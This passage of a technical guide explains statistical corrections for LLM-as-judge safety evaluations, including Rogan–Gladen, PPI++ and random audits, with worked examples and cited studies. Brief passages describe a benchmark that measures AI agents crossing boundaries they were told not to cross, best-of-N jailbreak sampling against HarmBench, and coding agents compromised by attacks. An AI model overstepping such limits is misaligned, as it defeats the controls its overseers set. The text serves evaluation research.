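The left side is largest at θ = 50%, so judges help most when about half of the responses are positive. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the judge helps only for rates between 17% and 83%. At 95% the range is 6% to 94%, and at 98% it is 2.2% to 97.8%. For a rare harm, then, the judge helps only if its false positive rate is lower than the unsafe rate. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 85%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1.4%.

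None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it. Both benchmarks measure preferences rather than safety, and their rates are much nearer 50% than those in safety tests.

Often an evaluation only needs to establish whether the unsafe rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for this from the same three variance terms. The test converts a limit α on the unsafe rate into a limit on the flagged rate, F + Jα, then lowers it to allow for the uncertainty. In the example, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a 5% limit on the unsafe rate becomes a 4.5% limit on the flagged rate, so the model passes with its flagged rate of 4.0%. A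 4% limit becomes 3.7%, and the model fails. Without a judge, finding 14 unsafe responses in a random sample of 600 would be enough to pass the 4% limit.

Feng and colleagues also prove that, if the judge is good enough, their test detects safe models more often than a test using human labels alone. But every practical method they compared did worse than an idealised version of their test that uses the judge's exact error rates. They call this difference the "oracle gap", and it arises because the practical methods have to estimate the error rates from a small labelled set.

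### Prediction-powered inference

If the labelled responses are a random sample, they can be used to estimate the unsafe rate directly as well as to measure the judge's errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses them only to measure the errors, so it wastes information. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them for both. For a judge with yes-or-no verdicts, PPI is the subtraction model from the GUM example.

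PPI can do worse than the human labels alone if the judge is inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuning parameter, λ, which controls how much the judge counts:

θ = (unsafe rate in the labelled set) + λ × (flagged rate in the test set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the labelled sample and the test set. If the judge flags 4% of the test responses but 5% of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably has a higher share of unsafe responses, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however bad the judge is, so the evaluator can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. When λ is estimated from the data, Angelopoulos and colleagues find the method "essentially never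 worse" than setting λ to 0 or 1.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, asked how small the variance can get. Their answer is an estimator based on the efficient influence function, a tool from statistical theory that identifies the smallest variance achievable, in large samples, under given assumptions. The estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated probability that a response with that verdict is unsafe:

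θ = (mean of μ(verdict) over all responses) + (mean of label − μ(verdict) over labelled responses)

μ(flagged) is the share of flagged responses that people label unsafe, and μ(passed) is the same share for responses that the judge passes. These would be about 51% and 0.4% in the running example. The second mean corrects any average error in μ. For yes-or-no verdicts, that mean is exactly zero if μ is estimated from the same labels. With graded scores, μ may be a fitted curve, and the correction then matters.

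For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator has the same variance in large samples as both PPI++ with the best λ and maximum likelihood. PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest. The gaps depend on the judge and the unsafe rate. The table below applies their variance formulas to the running example, with 600 randomly chosen responses that have human labels and 1,000 more that only the judge has scored.

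| Method | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.05 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.87 |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 0.63 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.32) or efficient-influence-function estimator | 0.54 |

So the judge helps if the evaluator uses it to refine the human count, not as the main estimate. The reduction from 0.63 to 0.54 points is equivalent to adding about 215 human labels. With unlimited judged responses, the 0.54 would fall to 0.48 points.

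In simulations with 2,000 responses, Chen and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%, and the share of responses with human labels from 1% to 10%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient-influence-function estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than PPI. When both error rates were 40%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the intervals from those two estimators. On real preference votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. These judges were much weaker than the one in the example, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and no simulated rate was below 10%. For a good judge and a rare harm, Rogan–Gladen intervals are closer to twice as wide as PPI++ intervals.

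### Random labels or chosen labels

The advantage of PPI++ depends on the labelled responses being a random sample from the same population as the test. The calibration set, with 200 unsafe and 400 safe responses, is far from such a sample. On that set the judge missed 30 unsafe responses and raised 8 false alarms, a net error of −3.7%. PPI would subtract this error from the flagged rate of 4.0%, giving an unsafe rate of 7.7%, about three times the Rogan–Gladen figure.

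Lee and colleagues showed this in simulations that kept the test accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%, leaving the judge's error rates unchanged. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and the other estimators became more biased as the two accuracies diverged. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed the result, even though it proposes a rival method based on graded scores. That method's bias reached 14 points in either direction when the share of positives was 30% or 70% in the calibration set and about 51% in the test set, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

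The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the new model's responses should use PPI++ or an equivalent. One who has only an existing, enriched calibration set needs Rogan–Gladen and has to accept the wider interval. A third option is to select responses for labeling with known probabilities, for instance every flagged response and one in ten of the rest, and weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability. Chen and colleagues sketch this extension of their estimator but do not test it.

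### Maximum likelihood with bounded errors

Maximum likelihood looks for the values of θ, S and F that make all the observed counts most probable. Let n₁₁ and n₁₀ be the numbers of unsafe labelled responses that the judge flags and passes, n₀₁ and n₀₀ the same numbers for safe ones, and k₁ and k₀ the numbers flagged and passed among responses without labels. The quantity to maximise is:

n₁₁ log(θS) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − S)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)F) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − F)) + k₁ log p + k₀ log(1 − p)

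where p = F + (S − F)θ, as before. With few labels, the best-fitting S and F can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore restrict each of them to an interval. They calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the labelled responses, starting from the assumption that all values are equally likely, and search only within those intervals. The method still assumes that labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population. It gives up a guarantee of no bias in return for less variance.

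Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B responded unsafely on SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labelled for safety, with LLaMA-3.3-70B as judge. The constraints reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which shortens an error bar by less than 5%. A second version groups the responses by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group. It reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce, so most of the benefit came from accounting for the judge making more mistakes on some responses than on others.

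Their theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes S and F at single values. If those values are exactly right, the standard uncertainty in the running example falls from 0.54 to 0.48 points. If they are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues show that an error in the false positive rate matters (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, the same ratio as in the Rogan–Gladen variance. By their formulas, fixing F would improve the estimate in the example only if the assumed value were within about half a point of the true one. Using intervals for S and F reduces this risk, but the proof does not cover intervals, or using the same labels both to set them and to fit the model.

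### Negative rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative estimate if the judge flags a smaller share of test responses than its measured false positive rate. With 15 flags instead of 40, the running example would give (0.015 − 0.02)/0.83, or −0.6%.

This can happen by chance, and often does for very safe models. If the true unsafe rate were 0.5%, sampling error alone would make the corrected rate negative about 30% of the time. The risk is greater when the specificity is estimated from few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products or films, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that narrowly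 avoids a negative rate. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of that variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people.

Edwards and colleagues point out that a negative rate may also mean the validation data do not apply to the population under study. In a safety test, the new model's safe responses may be easier to judge than those in the calibration set. The correction cannot distinguish this from chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a result many standard errors below zero.

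The usual remedy is to replace negative values with zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents overstep the limits set for a task, restricts its corrected rates to between 0% and 100% and presents them as a sensitivity analysis beside the uncorrected estimate. Cutting off at zero is reasonable for a single headline figure, but it discards the warning that a negative value provides. It also biases averages upwards, because it raises the estimates that fall below zero without lowering those that are too high. An evaluator who averages several tests should therefore average the raw corrected values before applying the cutoff.

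### A judge with little information

When J is close to zero, the flagged rate hardly depends on the unsafe rate, and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides one small, noisy number by another. The correction is undefined when J is exactly zero. If the judge in the example had a sensitivity of 12%, J would be 0.10 and the standard uncertainty of the corrected rate would be about 8 percentage points.

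PPI++ works better with a weak judge because the best λ shrinks as J shrinks. As the judge becomes useless, its scores drop out of the formula, and the estimate becomes the unsafe rate among the labelled responses. With labels for 600 randomly chosen responses, the uncertainty in the example would rise to at most 0.63 points.

Fiedler observed both behaviours on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge test. When the model Mistral Large judged the answers of Gemma 3, J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. PPI++ stayed closer to the true value, but changing the estimator does not make a poor judge more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before any corrected rate, and making weaker claims when J is low.

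### When the judge flags nothing

What a flagged rate of zero implies about the true rate depends on the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on an agent that took food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero or less here, whatever the specificity, because there are no flags to rescale.

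The problem came mostly from how the developers had connected the parts. A language model read the conversations and, in a set of 220, noted suspected bugs in 125. But the pass-or-fail check did not use those notes, and failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule. A calibration set that measured the language model's accuracy, rather than the accuracy of the final verdict, would have missed the problem.

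A zero can still support an upper limit if the sensitivity is known. False alarms only add flags, so the flagged rate is always at least Sθ, and the unsafe rate is at most p/S. For 0 flags in 1,000 responses, the upper end of the Wilson interval for p is 0.38%. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the limit on the unsafe rate:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.45% |
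| 20% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| Unknown | None |

Sensitivity determines the whole answer here, whereas it contributed less than 1% of the variance when the judge flagged 40 responses and people had measured the judge's sensitivity on 200 unsafe ones. These limits treat the sensitivity as exactly known, so estimating it from a real calibration set would make them looser.

Specificity provides a separate check. A judge with a false positive rate of 2% should falsely flag about 20 of 1,000 safe responses, and the chance that it flags none is about two in a billion. An evaluator who calibrated such a judge and then saw no flags should conclude that either the calibration does not apply to the new responses or something between the judge and the final count is broken.

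## Audits of judges against human labels

The corrections above require the judge's error rates, but estimates of those rates depend heavily on which responses people label. Researchers also disagree about whether error rates measured on one model's responses apply to another's.

### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, tested judges on responses to adversarial prompts. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent them to four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters under five conditions. They left the requests unaltered in one condition and altered them in the other four in ways that can make responses garbled or otherwise unusual. One of these four, best-of-N sampling, drew up to 10,000 responses per request.

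A judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled only responses it flagged. Their five-point scale ran from outright refusal to full compliance, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

The paper gives its sample size as 6,642 labels in the abstract and 6,442 in the introduction. The abstract's figure matches the total of the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272). The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped. Only 22% of the responses were harmful, so nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags that people checked were wrong.

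The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the four judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. When half the responses are harmful, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these judges had a J between 0.02 and 0.18. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the condition.

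Accuracy also varied with the model and the condition. On unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. The balanced subset has about 137 responses for each pairing of model and condition, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The 13-point gap is roughly twice its own standard error, and the researchers could have highlighted many other gaps.

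### What the filter does to accuracy

The way the researchers chose responses made low accuracy likely. StrongREJECT flagged every response in the set, so its accuracy on the balanced subset is exactly 50%, however well it does on ordinary responses. A judge that makes similar mistakes will also score close to 50%, and these judges do. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three judges all got wrong.

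The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a second judge scores the same 1,000 responses, of which the first judge flagged 40. (All figures are illustrative.)

| First judge's verdict and reference label | Responses | Second judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unsafe | 20 | 17 |
| Flagged, safe | 20 | 6 |
| Passed, unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Passed, safe | 955 | 949 |
| Total | 1,000 | 975 |

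The second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. It labels 97.5% of all responses correctly, but only 57.5% of the 40 that the first judge flagged. An audit of only those 40 would make the second judge look little better than guessing.

The study can't estimate any judge's sensitivity over all responses either, because nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed. The researchers explain that labelling passes would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. That is reasonable for studying false alarms, but it means their conclusion about coin flips applies only to responses that StrongREJECT flagged, rightly or wrongly.

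The filter is less of a problem for the study's finding about attack success rates, because correcting those rates requires labels only for flagged responses. The researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the case they highlight, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it, because false alarms had accumulated over thousands of responses per request.

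Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harm the judge missed. In the running example, it gives 4.0% × 0.5 = 2.0%, while the true unsafe rate is 2.5%. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, one flag has a 22% chance of being right, and ten flags have a 91% chance of including at least one that is right. Flags on the same request probably share causes, so ten flags are weaker evidence than the 91% figure suggests.

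The researchers also propose testing only on the 41 requests whose responses were easiest to judge. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline given as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. They chose these requests using accuracy on the same labels, so some of the gain may be luck. Dropping requests that are hard to judge also changes the measurand.

### Labelling passes as well as flags

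*ScopeBench*, the test of whether AI agents overstep the limits set for a task, avoids the filtering problem. Each task hides a code behind a boundary that the agent is told not to cross, so an agent that submits the code has certainly broken the rules. In the 1,213 runs where the agent did not submit the code, a judge read the record of the agent's actions and flagged 331 runs as violations. An expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts then labelled 50 of the flagged runs and 50 that the judge had passed.

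The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 sampled flags and found no violations among the 50 sampled passes. Flagged runs made up half of the sample but only 27% of all runs, so the researchers reweighted the results. Scaling the 14 false alarms up to all 331 flags gives about 93 false alarms and 882 correct passes, for a specificity of 90.5%. Without reweighting, it would have been 78%.

On an earlier calibration set labeled by five annotators, the same judge had a specificity of only 65.4%, based on 26 runs without a violation. With that figure, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a violation rate of −11% among the 1,213 runs, whereas the audit gives about 20%. The calibration runs may have been harder to judge, but part of the gap may come from the labels. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms there were on runs that one or two of the five annotators had also marked as violations.

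The audit also put the judge's sensitivity at 100%, but that estimate is uncertain. The audit found no violations in the 50 passes it checked, so the upper Wilson limit on the share of all passes that are violations is 7.1%, or about 63 of the 882. If the judge had missed that many, its sensitivity would be about 79%.

The researchers applied this pair of error rates to all eight models they tested, although the judge flagged from 9% to 49% of runs, depending on the model.

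### Whether one calibration can serve several models

Reusing error rates saves a lot of labelling, and Lee and colleagues make the main argument for it. They prove that the correction remains valid when the share of positive responses changes, assuming that the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. This assumption is plausible if the judge and its prompt stay the same, but they acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt might affect the judge differently in the two datasets. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

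Fiedler tested the assumption in May 2026 by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large, used as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's responses and 0.09 on Gemma's. Most of the difference came from sensitivity, because the judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's.

Fiedler then estimated the difference in accuracy between the two models in several ways. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

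| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

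In biology, the raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with error rates taken from elsewhere made the mistake more than twice as large. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated the difference between the models.

Fiedler recommends reporting ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models, with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the evaluator shouldn't share calibration between the models. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two nearly equal models.

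These results may not carry over directly to safety tests. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. If a model reasoned badly but picked the right letter, rejecting its reasoning would count as a judge error, even though the judge had followed its instructions. Both models were also right more than 70% of the time, so errors in sensitivity mattered most, whereas errors in specificity matter most when harm is rare.

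A larger study, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used fixed judges to assess 35 coding agents on 250 software faults, with the software's own tests as the reference. The judge GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent. All three judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable, even when Li compared agents on the same tasks. Correcting each new agent's score with the error rates measured on its predecessor increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

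Li also reanalysed 1,106 expert-labelled runs by web-browsing agents from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a dataset for testing judges. Using borrowed error rates increased the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In simulations of judges with the same error rates for every agent on a given task, borrowing usually reduced the error, so sampling noise doesn't explain the increase.

The very large error on the coding test is partly due to weak judges. Two of the three judges accepted about two-thirds of the typical agent's failed fixes, so J was low and the correction magnified every mismatch. A safety judge with a J of 0.83 would magnify a mismatch by only 20%.

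### The bias from borrowed error rates

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias exactly for large samples. In the notation used here, with "new" for the model under test and "cal" for the calibration set:

bias = [ θ(S_new − S_cal) + (1 − θ)(F_new − F_cal) ] / J_cal

The new model's flagged rate is θS_new + (1 − θ)F_new. Subtracting F_cal and dividing by J_cal gives the corrected rate, and subtracting the true rate θ from that gives the formula above.

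The term θ(S_new − S_cal) is the effect of the judge catching a larger or smaller share of harm in the new model than in the calibration set. The term (1 − θ)(F_new − F_cal) is the effect of a higher or lower false-alarm rate, and is usually the larger of the two when harm is rare. Dividing by J_cal magnifies both. The bias is zero if the error rates match or the two terms cancel.

Small mismatches can reverse a comparison. Suppose an evaluator uses the calibration set from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 2%, to correct the rates of two models. The sensitivity is right for both, but the false positive rates are not:

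| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| True false positive rate | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Flagged rate | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 2.4% | 3.0% |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two models, although the false positive rates are within half a percentage point of the calibration figure. Model B might write longer refusals that the judge sometimes mistakes for compliance.

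This can happen even if the judge isn't told which model it is scoring. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on the true label and on features of the response, such as length. A bias arises if a feature affects the judge's accuracy and is also more common in one model's responses. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't always remove the bias, because if the judge is usually wrong about some kind of response, voting makes it wrong more often.

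Another simulation used four agents whose runs differed in features that affect the judge. The correction used the judge's exact error rates for the calibration population, so any error came from applying those rates to other agents. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 points, their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and they never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The simulation shows that applying one population's error rates to other agents can produce large errors, but it doesn't estimate how large those errors usually are.

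As evidence that the problem occurs in practice, Ameur and colleagues report figures for three judges on *AgentRewardBench*. Sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third, which included runs cut off at a limit. They attribute these figures to "a prior analysis", which they did not cite or rerun. In *AgentRewardBench*'s own results by benchmark, a GPT-4o judge recognised 90% of one agent's successes on the WebArena benchmark but only 54% on WorkArena++. This gap is consistent with an effect of length, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. Li's reanalysis is stronger evidence that error rates differ between agents, although it does not identify length as the cause.

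Lee and colleagues suggest correcting separately for each type of response, but this requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated a judge whose accuracy depended on length, task type and number of tool calls, which made 48 groups. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell in groups with at least five labels of each kind, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points.

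### A random audit of the new model's responses

The alternative is to stop borrowing and label some of the new model's own responses, chosen at random with known probabilities. Ameur and colleagues tested this approach, which Chen and colleagues had only sketched, with an estimator called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW):

θ = mean over all responses of [ m + (R/φ)(label − m) ]

Here m is the predicted probability that the response is unsafe, based on the judge's verdict and other features. R is 1 if people labelled the response and 0 otherwise, and φ is the probability that the evaluator selected it for labelling. A response with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times if selected, so on average the labelled responses represent all the responses. Any error in m cancels on average, so even a poor judge does not bias the result. The evaluator must select responses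 at random, and the prediction for a response must not use that response's own label.

In the four-agent simulation, the audits kept the bias below 0.3 points for every agent, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 groups, labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs gave an average error of about 2 points, regardless of how many calibration labels were available.

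The evaluator can also choose φ to get more from each label. The best choice makes φ proportional to the standard deviation of the label given what the judge reported, so that people label more of the doubtful responses. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation this reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with equal probabilities. It helps much more when harm is rare and the judge is fairly good. In the running example, flagged responses are unsafe half the time and passed responses 0.5% of the time. With 136 labels, the standard uncertainties are:

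| How the evaluator uses 136 labels | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| Random responses, judge ignored | 1.34 |
| Random responses, AIPW | 1.09 |
| All 40 flags and one in ten passes, AIPW | 0.83 |

The last figure summarizes estimates that are not normally distributed. Only five of the 960 passed responses are unsafe, and there is a 59% chance that a one-in-ten sample contains none of them, in which case the estimate is 2.0%. If the sample contains one, that response counts ten times and the estimate is about 3.0%. The average over many audits is right, but an interval based on the normal distribution would be unreliable for any one audit. If all 96 labelled passes are safe, the upper Wilson limit still corresponds to about 37 unsafe responses among the 960.

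Evaluators also need to decide in advance when to stop labelling. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the evaluator recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every response. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but were wider.

For comparisons between two models, Li found that random audits worked with realistic numbers of labels. On the web-browsing data, 95% intervals from PPI++ had 90% coverage with 20 labelled tasks and 94% with 80. With 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels shortened the intervals by only 13% on the web-browsing data and 5% on the coding test.

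### When a model produces too little harm

A safe model produces too few unsafe responses for evaluators to measure the judge's sensitivity. They therefore measure it on unsafe responses from other models and apply that estimate to the safe model.

Evaluators don't have to borrow the false positive rate, because a safe model produces plenty of safe responses on which to measure it. They can even avoid estimating it by having people check every flag. The share of responses that the judge flags and people confirm as unsafe is the sensitivity S times the unsafe rate θ, so dividing that share by S gives θ. If people confirm 20 of the 40 flags in the running example and the borrowed sensitivity is 85%, the unsafe rate is 2.0%/0.85, or 2.4%. The standard uncertainty is about 0.53 points, half of what the Rogan–Gladen correction gave, and the check takes only 40 new labels.

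This calculation assumes that the borrowed sensitivity holds for the new model. If the judge caught only 43% of the new model's unsafe responses, the same 20 confirmed flags would mean an unsafe rate of 4.7%. The flags alone would not reveal this, but a modest audit of the passes probably would. The judge would have missed about 27 unsafe responses, and a one-in-ten sample of the passes would contain at least one of them about 94% of the time. An audit of a safe model can therefore detect a serious loss of sensitivity, though it can't measure sensitivity precisely.

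An audit measures a judge's errors relative to human labels, and its results apply only to the model whose responses people labelled. Some monitoring tools rescore a fixed set of labelled responses to check that a judge still works. Li points out that this can show that the judge has changed, but it can't detect new errors on a new model's responses, because none of them are in the set. Each new model therefore needs some fresh labels, at least for its flagged responses and a random sample of the rest.

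## Repeated-run experiments on prompts and decoding

An audit measures the judge's errors on one batch of responses. The count would also change if the evaluator drew different prompts, or sent the same prompts again and the system under test wrote different responses. Researchers send each prompt several times to separate these two sources of variation.

### The prompt set and the population behind it

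The flagged rate of 4.0% in the running example can refer to either the rate on these particular 1,000 prompts or the rate on the population of prompts they represent. In their February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They score correct answers, but the same distinction applies to flags. A developer checking whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a fixed list of prompts needs the rate on those prompts, while a reader who wants to know how the model responds to other harmful requests needs the population rate.

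Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the population of questions, and running each question several times narrowed them. Some pairs of models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

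A generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. In a typical model of this kind, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Fitting all the results together uses every system's answers to estimate each question's difficulty. The extra precision depends on these assumptions. A bell curve may fit a safety test badly if the system reliably refuses most prompts but refuses a few only some of the time.

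A mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments, so the averages alone would not distinguish the tasks. Keller and colleagues found that the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

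### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge flags a response to prompt i. The variance of pᵢ across prompts is the between-prompt variance, B. A single verdict on a response to prompt i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all prompts is the within-prompt variance, W.

Collecting R responses per prompt and averaging their verdicts divides W by R but leaves B unchanged. Averaging over n independent prompts then divides everything by n:

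variance of the rate for the population = (B + W/R) / n

variance of the rate for the fixed set = W / (nR)

B is missing from the second formula because the prompts in a fixed set never change.

Suppose the judge flags 1% of responses to 900 of the prompts and 31% of responses to the other 100. The average is 4.0%, as before. B is 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.27², or 0.0081, and W is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.0303.

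| Responses per prompt | Standard error for the population (points) | Standard error for the fixed set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.28 | 0 |

B and W add up to 0.0384, which is 0.04 × 0.96, the variance in the usual formula. So with one response per prompt, the usual standard error of 0.62 points already includes the variation from decoding. Adding a separate row of 0.55 points for decoding would raise the standard error to 0.83 points, which is a third too high.

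With ten responses per prompt, the evaluator should average the verdicts for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. Treating all 10,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 0.20 points, which is too small for the population of prompts and slightly too large for the fixed set. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on making generated text safer, avoids this mistake by resampling whole prompts, each with its three responses. It also reports the standard deviation across runs, with a warning that this is not a confidence interval.

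A single run isn't enough to determine how the variance divides. The same 40 flags could come from 40 prompts that always produce a flag and 960 that never do. W would then be zero, and repeating the run would not reduce the uncertainty.

### How much repetition helps

Unlimited repetition can reduce the variance for the population by a factor of at most 1 + W/B, which is 4.7 in the example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this factor for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompt templates. The median was 1.34 and the maximum 1.71, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Treating the runs as independent produced intervals that were about half the correct width for new problems and twice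 the correct width for the fixed set.

These models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would probably increase W. The programs' correctness is also weak evidence about refusals. But *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test of coding agents, had a similar result. An attack compromised 46.0% of single runs, and the share of cases with at least one compromise rose to 51.0% for two runs and 55.0% for four. If every case had the same 46% risk, four runs would have raised the share to 91%.

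The first two percentages are enough to estimate the split. The chance of at least one compromise in two runs is 2p − p², so the average of p² is 2 × 0.460 − 0.510, or 0.410. W is then 0.460 − 0.410 = 0.050 and B is 0.410 − 0.460² = 0.198, so repetition could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.25. The data combine several models, and differences between them inflate B, so the factor for a single model could be higher.

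Whether to add more prompts or more responses per prompt depends on their costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of responses per prompt as √(W × cost of a prompt / (B × cost of a response)). If a new prompt costs as much as ten responses, the formula gives about six responses per prompt in the running example and about two at the ratio of W to B that they measured. They recommend estimating W and B from a pilot with two or three runs.

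Repetition helps more when comparing two models. If both models receive the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract their verdicts prompt by prompt, which cancels any difficulty they share. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way on many benchmarks and found that within-prompt variance was typically larger than between-prompt variance. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding test, one run without pairing required a difference of 11 points between two models for a significant result. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

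### Prompts that come in groups

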